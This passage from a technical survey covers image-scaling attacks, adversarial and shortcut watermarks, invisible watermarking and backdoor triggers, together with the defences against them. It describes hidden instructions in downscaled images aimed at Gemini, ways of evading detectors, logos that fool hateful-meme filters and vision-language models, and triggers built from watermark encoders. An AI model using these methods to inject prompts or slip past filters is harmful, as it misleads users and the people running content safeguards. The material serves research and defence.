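To bring the average down to 50, an attacker could set 18 of the 25 pixels to black and another to 50. Quiring and colleagues built one attack that works this way and another that spreads the change over the whole block. Both made VGG19 give the target label every time, but the target was also visible in every full-size image. Spreading the change evenly altered pixels by about 95 brightness levels (root mean square), whereas the researchers counted anything below about 14 as a close match. Using only the 100 most similar pairs of pictures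 reduced this to about 40 levels, which was still too visible.

Pillow's kernels also resisted the attack. The researchers tried to make the changes less visible by altering two pixels freely and the rest by at most ten levels. This failed on all 120 image pairs with the bilinear kernel. It worked on one of the 120 with the bicubic kernel, but the target was obvious in that image.

### Rebuilding the sampled pixels

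A system that has to keep a vulnerable kernel can clean the image before resizing it. The median filter that Quiring and colleagues designed for this purpose works in four steps:

1. Use the kernel and the two image sizes to work out which source pixels the software will read.
2. Around each of these, take a window twice as wide and twice as high as the reduction ratio. At a ratio of 5, the window is 10 by 10 pixels.
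3. Leave out every pixel in the window that the software will read, since the attacker may have altered it. With nearest-neighbour resizing, about 96 of the 100 remain.
4. Replace the sampled pixel with the median of those that remain.

In the grey block, the median filter turns the dark pixel back from 50 to 200. To keep it dark, the attacker would have to darken about half of the surrounding pixels, which means changing 48 pixels instead of one. A faster version of the filter picks one of the surrounding pixels at random instead of computing the median.

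Both filters stopped every attack in the first round of tests. The median filter restored the original picture's label in at least 99.6 per cent of cases and preserved the label of at least 98.9 per cent of unaltered pictures. The random filter was less accurate, at 88 to 98 per cent on both measures, because it adds its own noise. Each filter took roughly a tenth of the time VGG19 needs to classify an image.

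The researchers then attacked the median filter with full knowledge of how it works. Their program altered the neighbouring pixels that were already closest to the desired value, which is provably the smallest change needed when the windows do not overlap. The filter blocked the attack until the attacker could alter about 40 per cent of each window, and altering even 20 per cent left clear traces of the target picture.

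This result depends on the two pictures being different. If the surrounding pixels have a median of 200 and the attacker wants a value of 50, many pixels have to change a lot. If the attacker wants 197, the changes can be too small to see.

### Adversarial noise hidden by resizing

Adversarial noise needs only small changes to an image. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined it with image scaling to attack models that return only their top label. Their attack builds on existing query attacks, including an improved version of Boundary Attack. It draws random noise at the size the model receives, then calculates a full-size change that produces roughly the same noise after resizing. This concentrates the changes on the pixels that the resizing software reads.

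To compare images of different sizes, Gao and colleagues divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the reduction ratio. They used OpenCV's bilinear kernel at ratios of 3 and 5, where it acts as nearest-neighbour scaling. At a ratio of 3, the attacker needs to change only one pixel in nine, so the adjusted length should fall to a third. On face photographs, after 20,000 queries, the median adjusted length was 3.58 for noise added directly to a 224-pixel image, 1.17 for noise hidden in a 672-pixel image and 0.70 for noise hidden in a 1,120-pixel image. These reductions are very close to the expected third and fifth.

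The table shows how often, in per cent, the attack changed ResNet-50's label for ImageNet pictures with an adjusted length of at most 1.

| Attack | 10,000 queries | 15,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added directly to the small image | 33.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| Noise hidden by resizing, no defence | 74.0 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Hidden noise, median filter, basic attack | 19.0 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
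| Hidden noise, median filter, adapted attack | 39.2 | 57.7 | 67.0 |

The basic attack works poorly because changing a pixel often leaves the median unchanged. If three pixels have values of 1, 2 and 3, raising the middle one above 3 has no further effect on the median. The adapted attack replaces the median with a weighted average when estimating how to change the image. With this adjustment, hidden noise worked more often against the filtered system than ordinary noise did against a model that receives small images directly.

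Quiring and colleagues' median filter defends against image-scaling attacks that hide a picture, but not against those that hide noise. They had presented their filters as a defence against every variant of the attack.

The random filter did resist attacks, even when the attacker had full access to the model. On average, its random choices give every pixel in the window equal weight. The attacker therefore has to shift the whole neighbourhood by three levels to shift the output by three levels, so resizing no longer helps to hide the noise. Area averaging should remove the attacker's advantage for the same reason. Neither defence stops ordinary adversarial noise, which alters every pixel.

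The combined attack also worked on Tencent's commercial image service. With 3,000 queries per picture, at a cost of $1.18, it changed the label for 51.7 per cent of pictures, compared with 21.8 per cent for noise that did not exploit resizing. The limit on the adjusted length was 2 in this test.

### Detecting altered images

Filters and robust kernels block an attack without revealing it, whereas detection is useful for checking a training set or tracing an attacker. *Decamouflage* (2020), by Kim, Abuadbba and colleagues, proposed detection partly because preventive filters can degrade the image. One of its methods shrinks an image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. Another counts spikes in the image's frequency spectrum, which shows how strong each repeating pattern is in the image.

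Ordinary pictures, such as those showing the evenly spaced bars of a radiator grille, can also have spikes in their frequency spectrum. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, found that counting spikes was no better than guessing at detecting attacks. They instead calculated where an attack's spikes must appear. If an image shrinks from 1,120 to 224 pixels across, the attack alters every fifth pixel. This pattern repeats 224 times across the image, so the spikes appear at 224 cycles per image width and at multiples of that number.

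Their "peak spectrum" method measures how strong the spectrum is at these positions. "Peak distance" measures how far the strongest spike in each region lies from the predicted position. Two other methods compare the image with a median-filtered copy, either as a whole or patch by patch. The table gives the accuracy of each method in per cent. Half of the test images were unaltered, so guessing would score 50. The researchers set each method to wrongly flag about 1 per cent of ordinary images.

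| Method | Whole picture replaced | Faint overlay of another picture | Small black square added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.0 | 99.7 | 81.0 |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9 | 99.7 | 89.8 |
| Median comparison, whole image | 99.8 | 93.5 | 50.2 |
| Median comparison, by patch | 96.5 | not reported | 76.4 |

The black square stands for a backdoor trigger and covers less than half a per cent of the shrunken image. Half of the test images are unaltered and easy to classify, so accuracy overstates how well the methods detect the square. Of the images with a square, peak spectrum detected about 81 per cent and the patch comparison only about 54 per cent. A multicoloured square was harder to detect and lowered the accuracy of peak spectrum to 78.8 per cent.

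An attacker who knows about the frequency methods can evade them. Weakening the spectrum around the expected spikes to a fifth of its strength cut peak spectrum's accuracy from 99.9 to 63.1 per cent for whole pictures, though the attack then worked only 83.7 per cent of the time. For the black square, accuracy fell from 87.1 to 48.5 per cent, and the trigger worked as well as before. Adding false spikes defeated peak distance in much the same way.

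A detector that compares an image with a filtered copy should be harder to evade, because the attacker would have to visibly alter the neighbouring pixels. But Quiring and colleagues inferred this from earlier tests of the filter and did not attack the detector itself. They note that an attacker might evade the patch comparison by spreading a trigger over several patches. They recommend using both kinds of detector alongside prevention.

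Their tests did not include hidden adversarial noise. Gao and colleagues had found that such noise evaded the *Decamouflage* detectors because its changes were too small to distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones.

### Lettering that survives resizing

Robust kernels and filters depend on the hidden content being confined to a few isolated pixels, and the large letters in the SISS attack are not. Area averaging barely affected that attack, and Zhao and colleagues found that a median filter, JPEG compression, blurring and random masking did no better. With each of these, the attack succeeded on 67 to 69 of 100 images, compared with 68 without a defence.

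The ScaleGuard defence checks whether a model reads the same text in an image at different sizes. It compares a 512-pixel view with nine smaller ones, made by shrinking the image to 256, 128 and 64 pixels, each with three different kernels. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text missing from the large view appears consistently in the small ones.

After setting the thresholds on separate images, the researchers tested ScaleGuard on 70 attack images and 70 matching clean ones. The attack's success rate fell from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent, and ScaleGuard rejected none of the clean images. With so few clean images, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 4 per cent.

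The researchers then retrained the image generator on eight images that had evaded ScaleGuard and tested 40 new ones. ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 42.5 to 15.0 per cent. It missed 6 of the 17 images that would otherwise have worked, compared with 17 of 43 in the first test, so the retraining gave the attacker no clear advantage. But this was only one round of retraining on eight images, and an attacker could repeat it many times.

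The extra computation may also limit ScaleGuard's use, because the model must read ten views of each upload. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the delay. They tested only one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, and again shrank the images to an extreme 64 pixels.

### What robust resizing still discards

When an image is downscaled by area averaging, an attacker cannot choose what the small image shows without visibly changing the large one. However, marks visible in the large image can still vanish completely from the small one, as in the AliasForge image pairs.

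The smallest pattern that vanishes when an image is downscaled depends on the kernel. Cakiroglu and colleagues showed that when area averaging halves an image, a pattern vanishes if it raises one pixel by one level and lowers its neighbour by one, whereas the bicubic kernel requires changes of up to three levels.

The kernel that best resists hidden pictures is therefore among the easiest to use for hiding a mark from the model. Changing the image size slightly does not reliably help either. Changing the ratio from 3 to 3.01 defeats the construction for the bicubic kernel, but not for Pillow's box filter, which matches area averaging at whole-number ratios. Recompressing an upload as a JPEG can break the exact match, though the mark may still be too faint for the model to detect.

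### Protections in the product

Trail of Bits, whose researchers hid instructions for Gemini in large images, advises companies not to rely on finding the least vulnerable kernel. The SISS results support this advice for hidden text. Trail of Bits recommends three measures instead, but reports no tests of how well they work.

The first defence is to limit the dimensions of uploads and avoid shrinking them. This removes the step that all these attacks exploit, but it suits only models that accept large images. A system whose model takes 224-pixel inputs would have to reject almost every photograph.

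Trail of Bits says a product that transforms images should show users exactly what the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. This preview could reveal a hidden picture or instruction, or show that a mark had disappeared. The preview offers no protection when an agent opens images on its own and nobody looks at them.

In the company's view, the strongest defence is to limit what a model can do. Text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive action, such as sending calendar data to an outside address, unless the user explicitly confirms it. Confirmation can prevent harm even after the model has followed a hidden instruction, whether the instruction was in an image, a web page or a document.

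## Visible watermarks and logos that change a model's output

An attacker can change a picture visibly by adding a watermark or logo. These marks are so common on photographs and documents that another one rarely arouses suspicion, even though it alters the pixels it covers far more than adversarial noise does. Some attacks search for the position, opacity or colours at which a mark changes the model's output. Others need no search, because the model learned in training to link a mark with a category.

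### Blending a mark into a picture

Software usually adds a watermark overlay by alpha blending, which takes a weighted average of two pixels:

$$G=\frac{\alpha W+(255-\alpha)H}{255}$$

$H$ is a pixel value in the host picture, $W$ is the matching value in the watermark and $G$ is the result. The opacity $\alpha$ runs from 0 (invisible) to 255 (solid). If the host value is 200, the logo is black and the opacity is 100, the result is 155 × 200 / 255, or about 122. The pixel changes by 78 brightness levels, while a common limit for noise perturbations is 8.

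Subtracting $H$ from both sides shows what determines the size of the change:

$$G-H=\frac{\alpha}{255}\,(W-H)$$

A white logo at the same opacity would raise the pixel by only 22 levels, because white is closer to 200 than black is. Pixels outside the logo do not change.

If the black logo covers a sixteenth of a 224 by 224 colour picture whose values are all 200, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 30. Noise that uses the full 8/255 budget everywhere has an L2 length of 12.2. Robust accuracy at 8/255 and a certified radius of around 1 therefore give no assurance against logos.

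### Searching for a position and an opacity

Jia, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, leave the logo's design alone and vary three numbers: its horizontal position $p$, its vertical position $q$ and its opacity, which they keep between 100 and 200. Their program looks for the combination that gives the correct label $t$ the lowest probability:

$$\min_{p,q,\alpha}\; f_t\big(g(H,W,p,q,\alpha)\big)$$

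Here $g$ blends the watermark into the picture and $f_t$ is the model's probability for the correct label. The attack is black-box and needs only these probabilities. A logo 56 pixels square fits into a 224-pixel picture at 169 positions in each direction, which gives about 2.9 million combinations with the 101 opacities. The program explores them in four steps:

1. Pick several random combinations.
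2. Improve each one by a local search, then jump to a random point nearby and search again, keeping the new point if the probability is lower.
3. Build a new combination by taking each of the three numbers from the improved version with a probability of 90 per cent, and otherwise from the original.
4. Keep the new combination if it beats the original, and repeat until the model gives a wrong label or the program reaches its limit.

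Starting from several points helps because a single search often gets stuck. With the smallest university logos, a single search succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the full method.

The table gives the average success rates, in per cent, on five ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG19, SqueezeNet, ResNet-101 and Inception V3. The scale is the largest share of the picture's width or height that a logo may span. The conference logos are much wider than they are tall, so they cover less of the picture at the same scale.

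| Scale | University logos | Conference logos |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 97 | 85 |
| 1/2 | 92 | 80 |
| 1/3 | 79 | 68 |
| 1/4 | 69 | 60 |

Any wrong label counted as a success. At the largest scale, a square logo covers four ninths of the picture at up to 78 per cent opacity, so it may just hide the object. Jia, Wei and colleagues give no success rate for randomly placed logos, and that comparison would show how much the search adds. Their test on face recognition is more convincing because they kept the marks to the sides of the face. The attack still succeeded 50 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the mark and its size.

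Filters designed to remove noise did little against these marks. Jia, Wei and colleagues tried JPEG compression and two neural networks that clean up pictures, ComDefend and HGD. With a university logo at the smallest scale, 82 to 94 per cent of attacks still worked, compared with 8 to 36 per cent for Boundary Attack, which adds noise. The logo's figures are higher than its success rates without any defence, so they probably count only pictures that had already fooled the model. The classifiers date from 2012 to 2016, and the results may not carry over to current ones.

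### Changing the colours inside a logo

A more recent attack also changes the logo's colours. In *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) keep the outline of an existing logo and fill it with a smooth two-colour pattern. Their program adjusts 20 numbers that set the pattern, colours, position and size. It needs only the model's scores, and tries 20 candidates per round for up to 200 rounds.

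The attack targeted two CLIP models, one for ordinary photographs and one for infrared images of the same scene. It counted as successful only if both models chose the attacker's label from a list of 30 or 31. On four datasets, the attack succeeded on 29, 45, 71 and 90 per cent of image pairs, while random patches never succeeded. The logos often depict the object named by the label, such as Evernote's elephant for "elephant" and Ferrari's horse for "horse", so part of the effect probably comes from the models recognising a small drawing and giving it more weight than the person wearing it.

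The researchers pasted the logos into digital images and used a small neural network to estimate how they would look in infrared. A logo printed on a real shirt might work less well.

### Watermarks that alter recognised text

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns pictures of text into characters. Ordinary adversarial noise is easy to see in these pictures because it leaves specks on white paper. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) instead confine the noise to the shape of a watermark.

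The OCR model reads a whole line at a time. It moves along the line and outputs probabilities for each character, or for a blank, at every position. Software then merges repeated characters and deletes blanks, so that "c, c, blank, a, t, t" becomes "cat". Many sequences give the same text, and the loss adds up the probabilities of all of them:

$$\ell(x,t)=-\log\sum_{a\in A}\;\prod_i p(a_i\mid x)$$

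$A$ is the set of sequences that reduce to the text $t$. The attacker picks a false text and solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\ell(x',t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\quad(1-\Omega)\odot(x'-x)=0$$

The mask $\Omega$ is 1 inside the watermark's shape and 0 elsewhere, so the second condition allows changes only inside that shape. The attack is white-box and, like projected gradient descent, takes many small steps along the gradient. One version starts from a pale watermark, which fills the gaps that scattered noise would leave. Another keeps only the changes that darken pixels, because lightening pixels blurs the letters and has no effect on white paper.

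Changing how the model reads one character usually requires changes around neighbouring characters too, since the model uses those characters as context. Chen and Xu tested the attack on a Chinese OCR model that distinguishes 5,989 characters, and changed the meaning of a page from a listed company's annual report. Tesseract, another OCR program, also misread some of their pictures, although they had not used it to compute the attack. A follow-up method, *FAWA* (2020), first finds a good position for the watermark over the target character.

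These OCR attacks use adversarial noise in the shape of a watermark, with pixel values computed from the target model's gradients. Adv-watermark instead uses an ordinary logo and chooses only where and how strongly to apply it.

### Watermarks as learned shortcuts

A watermark can also change a model's answer without being optimised to do so. In ImageNet's training set, many pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, often with the name of a carton factory. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that classifiers use the watermark as a shortcut for the category "carton". The carton pictures in the validation set have no such watermark, and ResNet-50 labels only 48 per cent of them correctly, compared with 76 per cent of all validation pictures.

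To measure the effect, the researchers put a transparent Chinese watermark in the centre of every validation picture. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points across the models they tested (10.6 in an earlier version of the paper). ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent overall but rose by 40 points on pictures of cartons. The watermark had this effect even though its characters, which mean "shortcut", did not match the wording in the training pictures.

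Wrong "carton" predictions account for only part of the accuracy loss. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points, so many of the new errors were probably in other categories. CLIP models lost 3.6 to 4.9 points of accuracy, although their average probability for "carton" barely changed. Some of that loss may come from the mark covering part of the object.

Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for other affected categories in 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They added seven random characters to each of 998 pictures and compared every category's logit with and without the mark. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked picture has a higher logit than a randomly chosen clean one. If two marked pictures have logits of 3 and 5 and two clean ones have logits of 2 and 4, the marked picture's logit is higher in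 three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means the mark makes no consistent difference, and one near 0 means it consistently lowers the category's logit.

GoogLeNet was the worst affected network, with 285 of the 1,000 categories sensitive to Chinese watermarks. Sensitivity here means a shift in the logit, which may be too small to change the label. Across the networks, affected categories included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has an obvious connection with Chinese text. Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals had weaker effects, mainly on categories that naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

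A controlled experiment shows how completely a model can learn to depend on such marks. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) assigned a symbol to each of five chest X-ray findings. They marked 90 per cent of the training images, and the symbols were correct on 90 per cent of those. They then trained the models further on a small set of unmarked X-rays and tested them on X-rays with no symbols, correct symbols and misleading symbols. The table gives the average AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a patient with the finding above one without it.

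| Model | No symbols | Correct symbols | Misleading symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Model first trained on X-rays and reports | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

When the symbols were misleading, the ordinary classifier ranked almost every pair of patients in the wrong order. Training on written reports reduced the dependence on the symbols but did not remove it. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that the link between symbols and findings was stronger than most real datasets would contain.

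### Finding logos that already work

An attacker can search for shortcuts that a model has learned from the web. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024), in *SLANT*, collected about 87,000 pictures, nearly all of them logos, from a public set of captioned web images. They pasted each one into the corner of test pictures and kept the logos that most often produced a chosen answer, after removing any that depicted that answer. The attacker must query the model but doesn't need its gradients.

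Some of these logos made CLIP-based filters classify hateful memes as harmless. As the researchers added up to four logos, the accuracy of two of the three filters approached the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and those two filters detected almost no hateful memes. Other logos made models describe people as greedy or hostile. Randomly chosen logos had little effect on any of the tasks, so the content of the selected logos caused the changes, not the covering of pixels.

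*SLANT* also found that logos chosen for their effect on CLIP changed the answers of LLaVA, a vision-language model with a CLIP encoder. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, extended the search to text. Earlier "typographic" attacks wrote the name of the wrong category on the picture. The new search excluded exact names and found near misses, such as "senors" for "senior", and loosely related graphics, such as red and white designs for "Japan". In the best cases, combinations of text and graphics reached success rates of 100 per cent, and marks found using one model kept 90 per cent of their effect on another.

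### Watermarked documents

Ordinary watermarks can also disturb vision-language models when nobody has chosen them to do so. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, put the word "MARK" in half-transparent black on 100 images of text, charts and tables. They asked four open models multiple-choice questions about each document and measured the relative loss of accuracy:

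$$\text{drop}=\frac{\text{accuracy without mark}-\text{accuracy with mark}}{\text{accuracy without mark}}$$

InternVL-2.5 had the largest drop in accuracy, 36 per cent, on chart questions with several correct answers. That would take a model from 80 to about 51 per cent accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL lost between 0 and 7 per cent in every test, so not all models of this kind share the weakness.

Five marks spread over the page usually did more damage than one mark of the same total area. Plain rectangles in the same places did less damage than the word, which suggests that the models respond to the word's meaning as well as to the loss of what it covers. With so few documents, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance. The researchers used fixed positions, and an attacker who searched for the most damaging ones could probably do more harm.

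### Marks that spoil a training set

The owner of a set of pictures can deliberately create a shortcut to stop others from training a useful model on the pictures. In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) gave every picture a visible watermark that identifies its category. They blended the number 263 at 50 per cent opacity into each picture of a Pembroke corgi, which is category 263 in ImageNet. The digits came from a collection of handwriting, and their shapes varied from picture to picture, which makes the marks harder to remove.

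The network learns to read the number because that is easier than recognising the dog, so it does badly on ordinary photographs, which have no number. The best accuracy on unmarked pictures fell from over 70 per cent to below 40 on CIFAR-10, and from over 50 to below 30 on ImageNet.

Another version, with a less prominent mark, also kept accuracy at or below 40 per cent. It set an average of 22 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture to full brightness, in a pattern specific to each category.

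This result warrants caution, partly because the training was weak to begin with: well-trained networks exceed 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers also marked the whole training set, whereas a photographer who marks only their own work affects only a small part of what a developer collects. This kind of watermarking has a different aim from a blended trigger, which uses the same arithmetic to plant a hidden rule and leaves clean accuracy largely intact.

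### Removing or diluting a mark

The most direct defence is to remove the mark before the picture reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues tried several removal methods on their recoloured logos, and the best cut the attack's success rate from 64.5 to 21.8 per cent.

*SLANT* includes two defences that need no further training. One uses a detector to find logos and covers them with black boxes. The other takes five crops of the picture, from the corners and the centre, adds a mirror image of each and averages the model's outputs:

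$$p=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{c=1}^{10}M(x_c)$$

A small logo in one corner is missing from some of the crops, so it has less influence on the average. Cropping generally worked better for ImageNet objects, but covering the logos worked better for memes because cropping cut off words that the filter needed. Neither method fully restored the original performance in every test.

Qraitem and colleagues tried to defend vision-language models by describing the suspicious text or graphic in the prompt, or by asking the model to describe it in its answer. This reduced attack success by at most 15 per cent. A company that does not know which marks are dangerous would have to describe every one.

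### Removing the shortcut from the model

A developer can also change the model, but only if someone has noticed the shortcut, which overall accuracy may not reveal. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, cite earlier work that found watermarks in about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset. Their method estimates how much each pixel contributed to a model's answer, then averages these contributions over named parts of many pictures. In a test with deliberately added watermarks, the watermark's average contribution was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. The method needs separate software to locate each part, including the watermark.

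Removing the features that respond to a known mark takes little effort. Bykov and colleagues took a DenseNet-161 network trained on ImageNet and ranked the outputs of its second-last layer by their sensitivity to Chinese watermarks. They left out the most sensitive ones and retrained only the final layer for a new task with 256 categories. Leaving out 0.5 per cent of the features greatly reduced the new model's sensitivity to the watermarks, and leaving out up to 10 per cent had no significant effect on accuracy. The ranking covers only the kind of mark used to produce it, so a different logo may still affect the output through the remaining features.

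Another option is to add watermarks at random to training pictures of every category, so that a watermark no longer predicts any one label. When Li and colleagues retrained the final layer of ResNet-50 this way, the accuracy lost to a watermark fell from 25.4 to 5.8 percentage points.

But reducing one shortcut can strengthen another. Li and colleagues showed this most clearly with UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars. In the training pictures, the background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, an object that did not match the type of car lowered accuracy by 11.0 points, and a background that did not match lowered it by 15.4. Resampling the training pictures to break the link between object and car type removed the loss from unusual objects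 but increased the loss from unusual backgrounds to 60.2 points.

The evidence that this happens with watermarks is weaker. Retraining a model on pictures with altered textures, so that it would rely less on texture, increased the watermark's benefit for cartons from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the increase amounts to three pictures. The loss of overall accuracy from the watermark grew by only half a point.

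Jia, Wei and colleagues saw a larger effect when they retrained ResNet-101 on pictures attacked with one university's logo. Attacks with that logo then succeeded 50 per cent of the time, below the 66 per cent average for university logos of that size on the original network. But the success rate of attacks with a conference logo rose from about 60 to 74 per cent.

To avoid such trade-offs, Li and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each known shortcut and one for unaltered pictures. They also trained a classifier that sets the weight of each layer. On ImageNet, this reduced the loss from watermarks to 6.2 points and made the model less reliant on textures and backgrounds. The method still requires a list of the shortcuts to correct.

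Training data alone cannot show which features will stay reliable on new data. If every picture of a carton had a watermark and no other picture did, the watermark would predict the label as well as the shape of the box did. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a proof that two different causal explanations can fit the same training data but imply that different features will stay reliable. Someone has to add outside knowledge, for example by editing the watermark out of some pictures while keeping their labels. Those edits cover only the shortcuts that people have thought of, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that a model may then rely on other shortcuts that nobody has tested.

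## Invisible watermarks and protective noise

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that carries a message, such as the name of the model that generated a picture. A matching decoder reads the message from the pixels. Unlike the logos in the previous section, the pattern is meant to go unnoticed, but it must survive the compression, cropping and resizing that pictures undergo online.

### Training an encoder and a decoder together

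Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, took their idea from adversarial noise. If a tiny change can make a network give a chosen wrong answer, they reasoned, another tiny change should be able to carry a message that a network can read. Their program trains two networks together:

1. Take a picture and a random message, for example 30 bits for a colour picture 128 pixels square.
2. The first network, the encoder, receives both and outputs a marked copy of the picture.
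3. Distort the marked copy by blurring it, cropping it or simulating JPEG compression.
4. The second network, the decoder, receives only the distorted copy and estimates each bit.
5. Compute the loss, update the weights of both networks and repeat with new pictures and messages.

The main part of the training goal is

$$\min_{f,g}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L}\,\|g(\tau(f(x,m)))-m\|_2^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{n}\,\|f(x,m)-x\|_2^2\Big]$$

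where $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the decoder, $x$ a picture with $n$ values, $m$ a message of $L$ bits and $\tau$ the distortion. The first term measures errors in the message and the second measures the change to the picture, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. A further term penalises marks that a third network can detect, which removed visible flaws from the marked pictures.

The rounding in JPEG compression leaves no useful gradient for training, so Zhu and colleagues trained with a substitute for the compression that only deletes fine detail. Athalye and colleagues similarly used approximate gradients to attack filters. A decoder trained without distortions got 50 per cent of the bits right after real JPEG compression, no better than guessing. Training with the substitute raised this to 85 per cent. The message also survived a crop that kept 3.5 per cent of the picture, because the encoder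 can repeat the message across the picture and the decoder averages over all positions.

An accuracy of 85 per cent is still too low for most uses. If errors were independent, all 30 bits would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. An error-correcting code, which uses some of the bits for redundancy, can help. The code the researchers tried used half the bits for redundancy. It recovered the full message when up to 5 per cent of bits were wrong, but usually failed at 10 per cent.

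Adversarial noise and watermarks both depend on small changes that networks detect and people overlook, but their goals are nearly opposite. An attacker cannot change the model, so they alter one picture until the model's output is wrong. A watermark developer trains the decoder to read the watermark correctly, and the finished encoder can mark any new picture in a single pass.

Marks from separately trained encoders also differ. A detection program with access to an encoder recognised its marked pictures 98 per cent of the time. When the program learned from five encoders of the same design with different random starting weights, it did no better than guessing on pictures marked by a sixth. These differences are no drawback for a watermark, which only one decoder has to read, but black-box attackers need noise that transfers between models.

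### Everyday changes and deliberate attacks

Google DeepMind's SynthID uses this design to mark pictures from Google's image generators. It had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026). Google now lets users turn off the visible mark on AI content but keeps the invisible one (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). In July 2026 the company signed an EU code of practice on marking such content. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists OpenAI and Apple among its partners.

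Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *SynthID-Image* and test SynthID-O, a version for outside partners that stores 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. They applied 30 kinds of change to 10,000 photographs and set each detector to wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures. The table shows the percentage of marked pictures that SynthID-O and two older systems, WAM and StegaStamp, still detected.

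| Changes to the picture | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, at random strengths | 99.98 | 90.6 | 72.5 |
| All 30, at full strength | 99.7 | 83.4 | 66.7 |
| Spatial changes, at full strength | 99.97 | 76.0 | 15.6 |
| Combinations of changes, at full strength | 98.1 | 56.0 | 27.5 |

Google DeepMind tested its own system and chose the changes itself, and not all the developers of the older systems had prepared for those changes. Even so, the gap is large, and human raters also found fewer visible flaws in pictures marked by SynthID-O than by any rival.

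These figures are for accidental damage. To resist an attacker, a watermark has to withstand the most damaging change, not just typical ones, which requires adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues consider this problem largely unsolved and sought robustness only against attackers with limited information and computing power.

### Marks that cause misclassification

Watermark encoders are trained without regard to other models, so a watermark can change a classifier's answer by accident. An attacker can also search for watermarks that have this effect. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2020) did this in *Generating Image Adversarial Examples by Embedding Digital Watermarks*, using a classical method instead of a trained encoder. The method separates a picture into coarse and fine detail and blends in a weak copy of a second picture. For each CIFAR-10 picture, their program tried up to 100 random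 watermark pictures, embedding each at most twice, until the classifier changed its answer.

The attack succeeded on an average of 95.5 per cent of pictures across eight networks, and on 66.7 per cent for a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The program could make 200 attempts per picture, so these rates do not mean that a typical watermark fools a classifier.

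The content of the watermark also mattered little. When the researchers used random noise patterns instead of pictures, the average on the eight networks was still about 90 per cent. Xiang and colleagues report 88.8 per cent, but their total for one network is about nine points lower than the average of that network's results by category. They do not report the size of the changes, so it is hard to compare this attack with adversarial noise limited to a fixed size.

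### Marks as triggers

A backdoor gives an attacker more control, because the model learns during training to respond to the mark. Most triggers are a single pattern, such as a white square, added to every picture, and many defences look for that shared pattern. Li, Li and colleagues avoided a shared pattern in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) by using StegaStamp's encoder, which draws a different pattern for each picture even when the hidden text is the same.

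The researchers marked 10 per cent of the training pictures, which came from 200 ImageNet categories, and gave the marked pictures the target label. The resulting classifier assigned that label to 99.5 per cent of marked test pictures. Its accuracy on unmarked pictures was 85.5 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent for a model without a backdoor. Marking only 2 per cent of the training pictures still gave a success rate above 95 per cent.

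The researchers judged that the marked pictures looked natural, but the changes were large by the standards of adversarial noise. The largest change to a value averaged 83 brightness levels, about ten times the usual limit of 8. The reported image quality implies a typical change of about 11 levels.

The triggers were also less specific to each picture than the title suggests. Moving a pattern from one ImageNet picture to another cut the attack's success rate to 23.3 per cent, but with face photographs the rate stayed at 98.1 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that faces are similar enough for the patterns to be interchangeable. Images of random noise also activated the backdoor almost every time once the encoder had marked them, so the classifier had learned to recognise the encoder's marks largely regardless of what the picture showed. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in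 Android Apps* (2025) applies the same kind of trigger to models in phone apps.

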